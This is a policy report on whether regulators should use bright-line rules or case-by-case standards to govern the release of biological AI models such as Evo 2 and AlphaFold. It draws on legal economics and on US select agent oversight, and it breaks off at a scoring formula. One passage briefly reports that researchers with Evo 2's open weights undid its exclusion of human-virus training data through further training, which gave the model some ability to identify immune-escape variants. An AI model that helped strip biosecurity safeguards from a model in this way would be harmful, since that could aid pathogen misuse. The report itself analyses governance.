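# Rules versus standards in regulating the release of biological AI models

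## What are rules and standards, and why do they matter for releasing a biological AI model?

Rules and standards are two ways of writing a legal command. With a rule, lawmakers fix the content before anyone acts: "do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour". With a standard, a judge or official settles the content when a particular case comes up: "do not drive at an excessive speed". The pair of speed limits comes from Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how lawmakers should choose between the two. A driver who faces the number can look at the speedometer and know where she stands. A driver who faces the word "excessive" has to guess what a police officer, and later perhaps a court, will make of her speed given the weather and the traffic. (Some legal writers say "principle" where Kaplow says "standard". The word here has nothing to do with technical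 norms such as ISO documents.)

The choice between rules and standards now matters in practice for artificial intelligence in biology. Developers publish models that predict what a mutation does or write new stretches of DNA, and some biosecurity experts worry that such models could help somebody engineer a dangerous pathogen. A government that wants to control how developers release these models can set a numerical limit, use a word like "excessive", or combine the two.

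Rules and standards are the ends of a range, and most real laws mix the two. "No faster than 55, or 40 in fog" is still a rule, only more detailed. A simple rule with a sharp boundary is often called a bright-line rule. "Drive at a speed reasonable for the weather, the traffic and the visibility" is a standard with part of its content filled in. A traffic code can combine a fixed maximum with a general duty to slow down when conditions demand it, so a driver doing 50 in thick fog breaks the law despite staying under the limit. Kaplow separates the amount of detail in a law from the timing of its content. However long or short the text, a law is a rule if its content is set before the conduct and a standard if it is set afterward.

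Lawmakers who write a rule have to set its content before they see the cases it will apply to. As a result, a rule can be over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids conduct its purpose gives no reason to forbid. Someone who drives at 60 on an empty, dry motorway at dawn breaks the 55 limit but endangers almost nobody. A rule can also be under-inclusive and miss conduct it was meant to prevent, since someone who drives at 50 in freezing fog obeys the limit and may well kill somebody. Both errors arise because speed is a proxy, a measurable feature that lawmakers use in place of the danger they care about. A standard that forbids "excessive" speed targets the danger itself, but it can still be inaccurate in practice because drivers and courts can misjudge what "excessive" means.

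### Biological AI models

A biological AI model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or systems. Definitions vary. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a proposal published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers tools trained on biological data and intended to give predictions, insights or designs related to biology. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) also includes any model "capable of meaningfully manipulating" substantial quantities of such data. The difference matters in a statute because a test based on training data, which a developer can look up, is closer to a rule, while a test of what a model can "meaningfully" manipulate requires judgement and is closer to a standard.

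AlphaFold is the best-known protein model. Jumper, Evans and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, presented it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to work out these shapes through laborious experiments. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits it with doing so accurately for the vast majority of proteins. A later version, AlphaFold 3, also predicts the structures of other molecules in the cell and how they interact, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*.

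Evo 2 is a DNA model, so it can train on the whole genome. A protein model is confined to the part that codes for proteins, which is only about 2% of human DNA, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports training on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from organisms of every kind. The model can score a mutation, for instance in the breast-cancer gene BRCA1, by how likely it is to disrupt function. It can also generate DNA sequences. In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, researchers gave its predecessor, Evo, part of a bacterial gene and had it complete the rest, much as a phone completes a typed word.

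Some of these designs work in the laboratory. *Evo 2*, a post from Arc Institute, which led the project, describes how the developers trained the model further on the genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and used it to write new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 propagated and suppressed the bacteria they were meant to attack. The developers hope that such phages will one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Designing a virus that harms people would be much harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), found no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown by experiment that it worked.

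### Release, and why publishing weights is final

Releasing a model means making it available to others, fully or in part. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies releases by how the developer handles the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users query the model through an application programming interface (API). It can give copies of the weights to approved parties under contract. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to copy, run and train further. Models released this last way are called open-weight models.

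Developers of biological models use all of these. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3 through a hosted service and publishes the code for running the model. But only researchers at non-commercial organisations may request the parameters, according to EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute. The company EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and gives away a smaller version for academic research. The Evo 2 team published its model's parameters, code and training data.

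Weights are the most important part of a model to control, but not the only one. Carter and Butchello note that a competent user who has the code and training data, and can afford the computing power, can train an equivalent model. Well-funded users could therefore get around a law that restricted only the publication of weights.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot get them back, because other people have copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, calls open-weight releases irreversible. The Arc Institute counts more than 88,000 downloads of Evo 2 from the code-sharing site GitHub and over 100,000 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and those copies would still run if the institute deleted its own pages. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer can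 no longer see what people do with the model or withdraw their access. The developer also can no longer enforce safety controls, as Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

Users also retrain their copies of a model, merge them with other models, strip out safeguards and upload the results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that a safety evaluation of the original does not carry over to the modified versions. For example, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and found that the model then did poorly on human viruses. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which other researchers with access to the weights undid this safeguard by training the model further on 110 harmful human-infecting viruses. The retrained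 model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

The analogy with driving is limited because a published model stays in circulation even if a court later finds its publication unreasonable. The court can fine the developer and warn others, but it can't end the risk from that model, whereas a driver's excessive speed ends with the journey and a ruling can deter speeding on later ones. This is partly an argument for rules, since a rule tells developers where they stand before they upload anything. But a regulator could also apply a standard before release, by reviewing a developer's application and deciding whether release would pose an "unreasonable risk", much as a planning officer assesses a building before construction starts.

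Developers often release biological AI tools openly, and how open a tool is does not seem to depend on how dangerous it is. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those 57, 82.5% had at least one open component. Of the tools the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and the analysts found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility. The sample is small and "potentially dangerous" is a judgment, so the percentages deserve some caution. Still, they give little reason to think that developers already hold back the riskier models voluntarily.

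### Accidents, misuse and the two kinds of oversight

Laboratories that work with pathogens are already subject to two bodies of regulation, biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety deals with accidents, such as a researcher infected through a leaking glove, and biosecurity deals with misuse, such as theft of a virus or an attack with it. In testimony to the US Senate, Wolinetz (2024) described biosafety as protecting people from pathogens and biosecurity as protecting pathogens from people who might use them for harm. Releasing a biological AI model raises mostly biosecurity concerns, because software cannot infect anyone. Biosafety becomes relevant when a well-meaning laboratory builds something that a model designed and it behaves unexpectedly.

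Oversight can be list-based or risk-based. List-based oversight applies when an organism, toxin or experiment appears on an official list. The US select agent programme, which IAPS's *Catching bugs* classes as a checklist-style system, works this way. Risk-based oversight depends on an assessment of the likelihood and severity of harm from a particular activity. Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO updates laboratory biosecurity guidance* reports that the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance encourages governments to adopt this approach. Pannu and colleagues grant that lists of pathogens set clear boundaries and make policies easy to follow, but they want evaluators of AI models to look at capabilities instead, because lists cannot cover technology that has yet to be developed. List-based oversight resembles rules and risk-based oversight resembles standards, but a list may determine only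 who a law covers and leave open what they must do to comply.

### Trigger and duty

A lawmaker can choose a rule or a standard separately for a law's trigger and for its duty. The trigger defines who or what the law covers, and the duty is what those covered must do. For the release of a biological AI model, the options might be worded as follows.

| | As a rule | As a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The law covers any model trained with more than X operations on mainly biological data. | The law covers any model whose release poses an unreasonable risk of misuse. |
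| Duty | Before release, the developer must run test Y and send the regulator the results. | Before release, the developer must take reasonable precautions against misuse. |

The "operations" are the additions and multiplications that a computer performs in training, known as floating-point operations or FLOP, and a trigger set at a certain number of them is called a compute threshold. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Compute is a proxy for risk, as speed is on the road, so a threshold could cover a very large model of harmless plant enzymes but not a small model trained on dangerous viruses.

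The trigger and the duty can each be either a rule or a standard. Suppose a university laboratory has trained a model that designs viral proteins. If the law has a compute trigger and a duty to take reasonable precautions, the laboratory can tell from its training log whether the law covers it, but then has to work out which precautions will satisfy an official. If the trigger is instead unreasonable risk and the duty is to run test Y, the laboratory may be unsure whether the law covers it, but it knows what to do if so. With two rules, the laboratory has little to guess, and how well the law works depends on whether X and Y were well chosen. With two standards, both the laboratory and the regulator have to exercise judgment at both stages.

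Carter and Butchello's framework is voluntary guidance and not law, but it shows how the mixture looks in detail. On the trigger side it sorts tools into four risk levels, from very low to high, by their capabilities for misuse. Three further factors can push a tool upwards: new experimental data in its training, an ability to produce designs unlike anything on record, and usefulness across many organisms. That is a standard with guidance attached. Their example of a low-risk tool, at level 2, is a broad foundation model that nobody has validated by experiment. Evo 2 fits the description except for the last part, given its 16 working phages, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether that moves it up a level. They would presumably agree that it belongs above level 1, the only level at which the framework allows full and open release. (Evo 2 came out almost a year before the framework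 did.)

Developers' obligations under the framework depend on the form of release as well as the level. A level 3 tool may be released in full to identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to want it. For a hosted version with proper oversight, users need only be identifiable and legitimate. A clerk or a script could do some of the checks on those users, such as confirming an email address or looking at a government-issued identity card. Others need discretion, such as deciding whether someone has given a "reasonable explanation" of an affiliation. Carter and Butchello decline to make the list binding and accept that decisions will rest on good faith, partly for reasons of fairness. Fixed tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-resourced institutions, and an independent researcher, or one at a new institute in the Global South, may fail them despite having a good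 purpose. In the terms used above, such a test is under-inclusive because it misses some legitimate users, so a restriction built on it is over-inclusive.

### Four measures for comparing them

This report compares the wordings on four measures. Legal certainty is how well a developer can tell, before release, whether a law covers its model and what the law requires. Compliance cost is the money, staff time and delay involved in finding out what the requirements are and meeting them. Small sums can matter because many developers are academic groups. Carter and Butchello report that groups with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to keep up even a simple registration process.

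Enforceability is whether an authority can detect a breach, prove it and do something useful about it. For open weights, the last is the difficult part. Regulator capacity is the expertise, staff and money an authority needs to write the law, apply it and keep it up to date. These measures trade off against one another. In Kaplow's analysis, rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. Applying a standard is expensive in biology because properly assessing one tool requires knowing how people develop bioweapons, where they get stuck and what kinds of attacker might try. Carter and Butchello find that many developers have neither that expertise nor the means to buy it. A regulator that had to judge each release under a standard would need the same scarce experts.

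## When does legal theory favour a rule over a standard?

In Kaplow's analysis, the choice between a rule and a standard depends mainly on how often the law will apply. Lawmakers who write a rule work out what the law requires once, in advance. If they enact a standard, the people who want to obey it and the courts that enforce it have to work that out instead, and may have to do so again for every new case. A rule therefore usually makes sense when thousands of people will face the same question, while a standard can spare lawmakers from working out an answer to a question that might come up twice in a decade or never.

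### Kaplow's model

Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards at three stages. The first is promulgation, when lawmakers write and adopt the law. A rule usually costs more here, because setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour takes traffic studies and an argument about the number, while "drive at a reasonable speed" takes hardly any research. In the second stage, people decide how to act, and some of them pay for legal advice first. A lawyer can look up a rule, but to advise on a standard she has to predict what a court would decide. In the third stage, enforcement, a court that applies a rule has to establish only what the defendant did, while a court that applies a standard also has to decide what the defendant should have done.

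The model compares a rule and a standard with the same content. In the driving example, a court deciding what speed was "reasonable" would choose 55, the same limit lawmakers would have chosen. Real courts may well choose something else, but the assumption separates the effect of timing from the question of who chooses better limits. The result depends on what people know when they act, which gives three cases.

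In the simplest case, nobody looks into the law. People act on the same guess under a rule as under a standard, so their conduct is the same and nobody pays for advice. Lawmakers only have to compare the extra cost of writing the rule with what it saves in later proceedings. Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, which restates and critiques the model, draws the lesson that a legislature should not bother with the research a rule needs if accidents will be rare and courts judge them efficiently.

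In another case, everybody takes advice under either form, as a company with a legal department may well do. Conduct is again the same, because the content is the same, but a standard now costs more in advice as well as in proceedings. Let k be the extra cost of making the rule and n the number of actors. Let c be the extra cost of advice for each actor under a standard, p the chance that an actor ends up in a proceeding, and e the extra cost of that proceeding under a standard. Leaving precedent aside, the rule costs more overall only if

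k > nc + npe

Every actor pays c, but e arises only in the fraction p of cases that reach a proceeding. If nobody takes advice, c drops out and the condition becomes k > npe.

The remaining case is the one where people learn a rule but not a standard. Posner finds this plausible, since anybody can read a number in a statute, while predicting a court's decision means studying a body of case law. Here the form of the law changes what people do. Those who know the rule take the precautions it calls for. Those who face the standard act on a guess, and some take too little care while others take too much. A rule therefore has a further advantage, the gain from better-chosen precautions, less whatever people spend on looking the rule up. If b stands for that net gain per actor, the rule costs more only if k > nb + npe. (The letter b is shorthand for a longer calculation in Kaplow's model.)

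Most populations include people who differ in how much effort they would put into learning the law. Among developers of biological models, a large company would probably consult its lawyers under either a rule or a standard. A university group might read a two-page rule but never commission an opinion on what "unreasonable risk" means, and a hobbyist might not read even the rule. Posner points out that the right choice then depends on the size of each group and on how much each would gain.

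### An invented example

Suppose a government wants to control which biological models developers may publish with open weights. It can write a detailed rule, or it can adopt a standard that forbids releases posing an "unreasonable risk". The figures in this example are invented. Writing the rule costs $4 million (k) more than enacting the standard. Under the standard, each developer spends an extra $20,000 (c) on advice. One release in 50 leads to a proceeding (p = 0.02), and each proceeding costs an extra $200,000 (e) if the court must apply the standard.

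The standard then costs an extra $24,000 per release ($20,000 + 0.02 × $200,000). Dividing $4 million by $24,000 gives a break-even of about 167 releases, so the rule is cheaper only if the government expects more than that. The break-even changes a good deal depending on what developers know and how often officials get involved.

| Invented situation | Extra cost of the standard per release | Break-even number of releases |
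|---|---|---|
| No developer takes advice; 1 release in 50 leads to a proceeding | $4,000 | 1,000 |
| Every developer takes advice; 1 in 50 leads to a proceeding | $24,000 | about 167 |
| Every developer takes advice; 1 in 10 leads to a proceeding | $40,000 | 100 |
| Every developer takes advice; the regulator reviews every release beforehand | $220,000 | about 18 |

In the last row p equals 1, because every release leads to a proceeding. An office that applies "unreasonable risk" to each application has to spend the extra $200,000 each time. Such an office might suit a country that expects only a handful of releases, but the cost adds up quickly. The row's break-even may be slightly too low, because a developer who will get an official answer anyway might spend less on lawyers. Even if the developer spent nothing extra, the break-even would rise only to 20.

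These sums compare the cost of running two laws that Kaplow assumes have the same content. They leave out the damage from a dangerous release and the loss when a developer withholds a useful model.

### Where would a lawmaker get such numbers?

Posner doubts that a legislature could estimate the model's inputs, which include the cost of writing a rule, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident among informed and uninformed people. Hearings thorough enough to supply these numbers would also show what the rule should be, so the legislature might as well enact it. Before holding narrower hearings, the legislature would have to decide whether they were worthwhile, which raises the same problem and leads to an infinite regress. Relying on general knowledge doesn't help much either, in Posner's view, because legislators who know enough to choose between a rule and a standard would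 probably also know enough to write the rule.

For biological models, Posner's objection can be partly answered, because counting releases is easier than finding out which ones are dangerous. A ministry could learn from public model repositories roughly how many protein design tools appear each year, even if it didn't know what level of capability should worry it. If it expects five similar releases, or five thousand, it doesn't need precise values for c and e to know which side of the break-even point it is on. If it expects around 100, the choice depends on guesses about those values, and Posner's objection has force.

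Posner accepts that the regress is not a decisive objection to economics, and that a model can usefully draw attention to things that matter even when nobody can measure them exactly. He also makes the empirical objection that lawmakers rarely behave as the model describes, since legislatures mostly copy earlier statutes, foreign laws or the common law. This counts against the model as a description of how laws are made. It is less damaging if the model serves as advice, although a legislature that copies a number from elsewhere avoids most of the cost k and may get a limit that nobody has researched for its own circumstances.

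### What precedent changes

The break-even figures are based on the assumption that every proceeding starts from scratch. In many legal systems, however, a court's decision binds or at least guides later courts. Once a court has ruled that publishing a certain kind of model is unreasonable, the next developer's lawyer can look up the ruling. Kaplow treats this as a standard turning into a rule. Lawmakers who expect this to happen are in effect choosing whether the research is done before anyone acts or at the first dispute.

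With the invented figures, one release in 50 leads to a proceeding, so the first would come, on average, at the fiftieth release. By then developers would have spent an extra $1 million on advice. If the court's ruling settled the matter for everybody at an extra cost of $200,000, the standard would have cost $1.2 million more to run, well below the $4 million for a rule. Waiting might also cost very little, since there is a 36% chance that none of the first 50 releases would lead to a proceeding. And the court might know more about the technology by then than lawmakers do now.

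The saving disappears if the court has to do the same research that lawmakers would have done. The court would then spend the same $4 million, on top of the $1 million that developers had already paid for advice. A court may also do too little research, because the parties pay for evidence that helps them win and have little reason to fund a study that would mainly benefit later developers.

A well-known rule in American law came out of one accident and turned out badly. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a case about a driver killed at a railway crossing, Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is close must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Cardozo narrowed that ruling, partly because getting out can be useless or even dangerous. A train may arrive by the time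 the driver is back behind the wheel. The court went back to asking what a reasonable driver would do.

According to Posner, courts tend to derive a rule when earlier decisions on recurring facts used similar reasoning and reached similar results, and tend to assert a standard when decisions are sparse or inconsistent. Disputes over biological models would probably be rare for years, and the models in them would differ. A regulator that reviews models before release would produce decisions faster, but much of the benefit of precedent is lost if developers see only approvals and refusals without the regulator's reasons. The regulator may be reluctant to publish them, since a detailed account of why a model is dangerous could help somebody misuse it.

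### How long a rule lasts, and which releases count

A rule must stay in force long enough to pay for itself. Suppose that in the invented example developers publish 60 similar models a year, and one in 50 leads to a proceeding. The rule saves $1.44 million a year and recovers its $4 million in a little under three years. If new training methods make it obsolete after two years, it will have saved only $2.88 million, and the government would have done better with the standard. If each rewrite costs another $4 million and also lasts two years, the government loses $1.12 million each time.

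Rewriting the rule might be cheaper than starting afresh, however. If each rewrite cost $1 million, the second version would more than pay for itself, and by the end of the fourth year the rule would have saved $5.76 million against $5 million spent. If every release were reviewed, the rule would recover its original cost within four months, so even a short-lived rule could be worth writing. A rule's value therefore depends on how many releases each version covers before it has to be replaced. A standard can accommodate new methods without any change to its text, although the precedents and guidance that made it predictable will also become outdated.

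Only releases similar enough for the law to treat alike should count towards n. Suppose a government expects 200 releases of biological models, which is above the break-even of 167. Of these, 80 predict protein structures, 70 are DNA models and 50 design viral proteins. If each group needs its own rule at $4 million, none comes near the break-even. Even if the groups could share some of the research, so that the government spent $3 million on common work and $1 million on each rule, the total would be $6 million, and 200 releases would save only $4.8 million. The worldwide count of biological tools that Chan and colleagues cite is therefore a poor guide to n, because the tools do many different things.

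A government could also put all 200 releases under a single rule and ignore the differences between them. Kaplow's formula favours this option because it assumes that the rule's content is as good as the standard's, which would not be true here. If the single rule wrongly blocked one more release in 50 than a court would have, and each blocked model would have brought benefits worth $1.2 million, the average loss would be $24,000 per release, which would cancel the whole saving. Wrongly permitting one very dangerous model could cause far greater losses.

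### Timing and complexity

Rules and standards have to be compared at the same level of detail to show the effect of timing, meaning whether the law's content is set before or after people act. Lawyers often say that rules are over-inclusive and under-inclusive and that standards avoid this. Kaplow thinks this claim confuses timing with detail, because people tend to have a simple rule and a complex standard in mind.

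*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 article by Colin Diver, compares three possible wordings for a regulation on when airline pilots must stop flying. The aim is for a pilot to retire once the expected cost of the accidents she might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The first wording bars anyone from flying a commercial aeroplane after their sixtieth birthday, and closely follows a US regulation from 1959. The second bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third consists of tables that list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

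Diver judges such wordings by three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have a clear and widely shared meaning, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match the policy behind it. The birthday limit is highly transparent and accessible, but it grounds many pilots who should still be flying and may let some fly who should not. "Unreasonable risk" seems congruent, but people will interpret it differently. The tables could be transparent and congruent, but they would be hard to use.

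In Kaplow's terms, the birthday limit is a simple rule and the tables are a complex rule. "Unreasonable risk" is a standard, and its complexity in use can't be predicted from its wording. A medical board could apply it by running every test in the tables or by considering only the pilot's age. If the board considered only age, the standard would produce the same errors as the birthday limit. Diver makes a related point about clarity. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two wordings would be equally transparent.

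Diver also shows that the trade-offs are hard to avoid by revising a law. An official might soften the age limit with an exception for fit pilots, but then has to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying. The tables would do better, but they would make the rule complex again. The official could instead revise the standard by adding that a judgment of unreasonable risk should take account of age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience, but without weights for those factors, pilots would know little more than before.

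Legislators face the same choice with biological models. A simple rule could forbid publishing the weights of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A complex rule could use tables to classify models by training data, functions and test results. A standard could forbid releases that pose an unreasonable risk. The tables might classify models more accurately than the compute limit, but they would raise k, because the regulator would have more to research, and developers would need longer to work out which category their models fall into.

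Complexity and timing are separate questions, but complexity adds more work when regulators settle the details in advance, because they have to consider combinations that may never occur. Ten yes-or-no features of a model produce 1,024 combinations, and developers will probably build only a small share of them. An official who applies a standard needs to study only the models submitted for release. Writing detailed rules in advance is therefore most worthwhile when the same combinations recur often. When models vary widely and each type is rare, the case for leaving the details until someone applies to release one is stronger.

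Writing a number into law can also make it hard to change. The US age limit for airline pilots stayed at 60 until 2007, when Congress raised it to 65, although people had argued for decades about whether age was a sensible test. Kaplow's formula assumes that lawmakers replace a rule when it stops working well. If they don't, the rule can last long enough to save many times what it cost to make in legal fees, while its results get worse.

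### When damages come too late

In the standard economic account of accidents, the law deters harm by threatening a later penalty. A person who expects to pay for the harm she causes will take precautions whenever they cost less than the expected payment. Kaplow's model relies on a similar threat, since nobody would buy legal advice about a law that could never cost them anything. It also assumes that people calculate sensibly under uncertainty, which experimenters have tested for vague laws. Deterrence may fail for the release of biological models, because the penalty may be far smaller than the harm and may come after other people have copied the weights.

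Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, studies when such penalties are enough by comparing liability, under which an injurer pays damages after an accident, with safety regulation, under which an authority controls the activity directly. He identifies four considerations: what the authority and the private parties each know about the risks, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

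A small calculation, again with invented figures, illustrates the problem of inability to pay. A laboratory with $2 million in assets wants to publish a model. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody will use the model to cause $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000. For $20,000, the laboratory could take a precaution that removes the danger. Society would want it to do so, but the laboratory can't lose more than its $2 million, so its expected payment is only $200. If investigators would trace the harm back to the model one time in four, the expected payment falls to $50. A laboratory that cared only about money would skip the precaution.

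Most researchers care about more than money, but hardly any developer could pay for the damage from a serious epidemic, even with help from a university or an insurer. Tracing an attack to a particular model would also be difficult, especially if the attacker ran a private copy.

Shavell's other two considerations give a less clear answer. Developers generally know more about their own models than an authority does, which favours liability because it lets them choose the precautions. But as Carter and Butchello report, many developers know little about how people make bioweapons, and a government may have classified knowledge that it can't share. Administrative cost also favours liability, at least while harm is rare, because courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator must also supervise harmless releases. Overall, the case for acting before release looks strong for models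 that could contribute to a catastrophe, but weak for the many models whose worst plausible result is a modest loss the developer could pay for. In the working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained in important ways.

Courts deciding liability and regulators acting in advance can each apply either a rule or a standard. Shavell's argument therefore supports controlling dangerous releases beforehand, but it does not show that the control should be a rule. Prior control does affect p in Kaplow's model. If a regulator examines every release to prevent irreversible harm, each one leads to a proceeding, and the break-even in the invented example falls from 167 to 18. This strengthens the economic case for a rule, provided that the releases are similar and the regulator knows what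 the rule should require.

Shavell's work also shows how the formula can mislead. A laboratory with an expected payment of $200 would not spend $20,000 on advice about a standard. Removing that expense raises the break-even from 167 to 1,000 and makes the standard look much better, but the saving arises because developers are ignoring the standard.

One remedy is to penalise the release itself without waiting for harm. Under a rule, an authority could fine a developer that publishes a model without running a required test, and could set the fine at an amount the developer can pay. It could do the same under a standard, by fining a developer that took unreasonable risks before any harm occurred. The authority still couldn't recall the weights by fining the developer, so it would also want the power to stop an upload.

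Liability can remain in place alongside such controls. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) uses a mathematical model to find that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care. Regulators lack perfect information, and the threat of damages is too weak when injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using the two together is generally better. For a biological model, a regulator might set a rule requiring fixed tests before release, and a court could still apply a standard after harm, holding the developer liable if the model passed the tests but the developer knew of a danger they missed.

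### Objections from outside economics

Much of the debate over rules and standards concerns fairness, power and political ideals. Diver acknowledges these values but doubts they can settle the choice, because they favour different qualities in a law. A transparent law helps officials treat like cases alike, an accessible one lets people take part in applying the law to themselves, and a congruent one produces the morally right result more often. Diver therefore uses social costs and benefits as a common measure. Other legal theorists think this leaves out much of what matters in the choice.

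Duncan Kennedy argued in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) that a preference for rules or standards tends to go with a view of how people should live together. He associated rules with individualism, in which people may pursue their own interests within known limits, and standards with altruism, in which people owe each other some consideration and a judge may ask whether they showed it. He also observed that a rule lets a bad actor come as close as possible to the prohibited conduct without breaking the rule. A developer could train a dangerous model with slightly less compute than a threshold allows and truthfully claim to have complied. Somebody who sees publication as a developer's right may accept that as a consequence of liberty, while somebody who thinks scientists owe the public a duty of care will find it outrageous. Better estimates of k and n would not resolve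 this disagreement.

Kennedy's pairing is a tendency with many exceptions. A strict ban on publishing certain weights would be a rule, but its supporters might well defend it as a duty to others. Even so, he explains why people who agree about the likely costs can still disagree about the form of a law.

Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule has to carry weight even where it gives a worse result than applying its purpose directly would. A restaurant that wants to protect its customers from annoyance may put up a sign saying "no dogs". The sign excludes a quiet dog and admits a person who shouts. If the staff let in every dog that seems well behaved, they are applying the sign's purpose and treating the sign itself as a rule of thumb. One reason to accept the worse results is that the people applying the law may judge badly if left to themselves.

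The strength of Schauer's argument depends on who would assess a biological model. A developer that has spent two years on a model and hopes to publish it before a rival does may too readily conclude that the risk is reasonable, so the argument supports a firm rule there. It is weaker against a standard applied by an independent, expert office, though such an office can also be wrong or come under pressure. In later work, Schauer noted that rules and standards tend to converge in practice, because people who have to apply a vague standard develop rules to make it manageable, and people stuck with a rigid rule find exceptions.

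Cass Sunstein took a more pragmatic view in *Problems with Rules* (1995). He credited rules with limiting bias and favouritism, making law predictable and sparing officials from arguing every case from first principles. People can also agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it. A legislator who fears an engineered pandemic and one who mainly wants to restrain large AI companies could vote for the same compute threshold. But Sunstein also stressed that rules can become outdated and can produce unfair results in cases nobody foresaw. He thought the choice should depend on context, including how likely officials are to err with a rule and without one. His approach resembles the economic one but includes a wider set of values and has no formula. Under either approach, officials may not know what compliance would cost each developer, because that information is often private.

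Pierre Schlag doubted that anyone could settle the matter in general. In *Rules and Standards* (1985), he described the debate as a set of stock arguments, each with a stock reply. One argument for rules is that people know what is allowed, and the reply is that people then do as much harm as the rule permits. One argument for standards is that uncertainty makes people careful, and the reply is that it also deters them from useful activity. Lawyers can repeat these exchanges about almost any law without reaching a conclusion. Kaplow's model, published seven years later, partly avoids this problem by specifying when one side is right, though only about cost.

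Schlag's criticism is easy to confirm for biological models. Supporters of a compute threshold can say that it gives developers certainty, and opponents can reply that developers will then know exactly how much compute they can put into a dangerous model before anybody checks it. Both are correct, so to settle the disagreement they would need to know how many dangerous models fall below the threshold and how many harmless ones exceed it.

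## Do list-based and risk-based biosafety correspond to rules and standards?

List-based and risk-based biosafety only partly correspond to rules and standards. A laboratory can check its freezer against a list of pathogens, so the list usually works as a rule. But in the best-known list-based regime, standards govern much of what a covered laboratory must then do. A risk assessment can also lead to a rule. The US government now assesses risk to identify the pathogen research that concerns it most, and then refuses outright to fund that research.

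### The US select agent programme

Congress created the select agent list in 1996, when it told the US health department to list the biological agents and toxins that could threaten public health and to regulate their transfer. After somebody sent anthrax spores through the US mail in 2001, Congress restricted access to the agents and added security requirements (Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, 2022, *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the select agent programme for human pathogens, and the Department of Agriculture runs it for animal and plant pathogens.

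A laboratory can usually tell whether the programme covers it. One that holds Ebola virus or the plague bacterium must register. The regulations set quantity limits for toxins, so a researcher may keep up to a milligram of botulinum toxin without registering. Several of the duties are just as definite. The laboratory must name a responsible official, put its staff through a federal background check and get approval before it ships an agent.

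It must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the regulations are much less specific about these. The security plan must be based on a risk assessment of the site, with protection graded to the risk of the agent and its intended use. The biosafety plan must be proportionate to the same risk. A laboratory that keeps three frozen vials of a listed virus and one that infects animals with it need very different plans, so reviewers and inspectors have to judge whether each plan is good enough. *Catching bugs*, from IAPS, describes the programme as checklist-style, so that description fits how laboratories come under the programme better than what it requires of them.

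Officials must apply another standard when they decide which agents belong on the list. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 requires the health secretary to review the list at least every two years. The secretary must consider an agent's effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, how well drugs and vaccines work against it, and any other criteria that seem relevant. The Act assigns no weights to these criteria. Pillai and colleagues explain that CDC has relied on experts to rank the agents.

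Pillai and colleagues tried to make the ranking more systematic. They compiled fact sheets on 73 pathogens, some of them never listed, and scored each from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, such as fatality rate and transmission. The total for a pathogen is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by a weight:

total = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₁₅w₁₅

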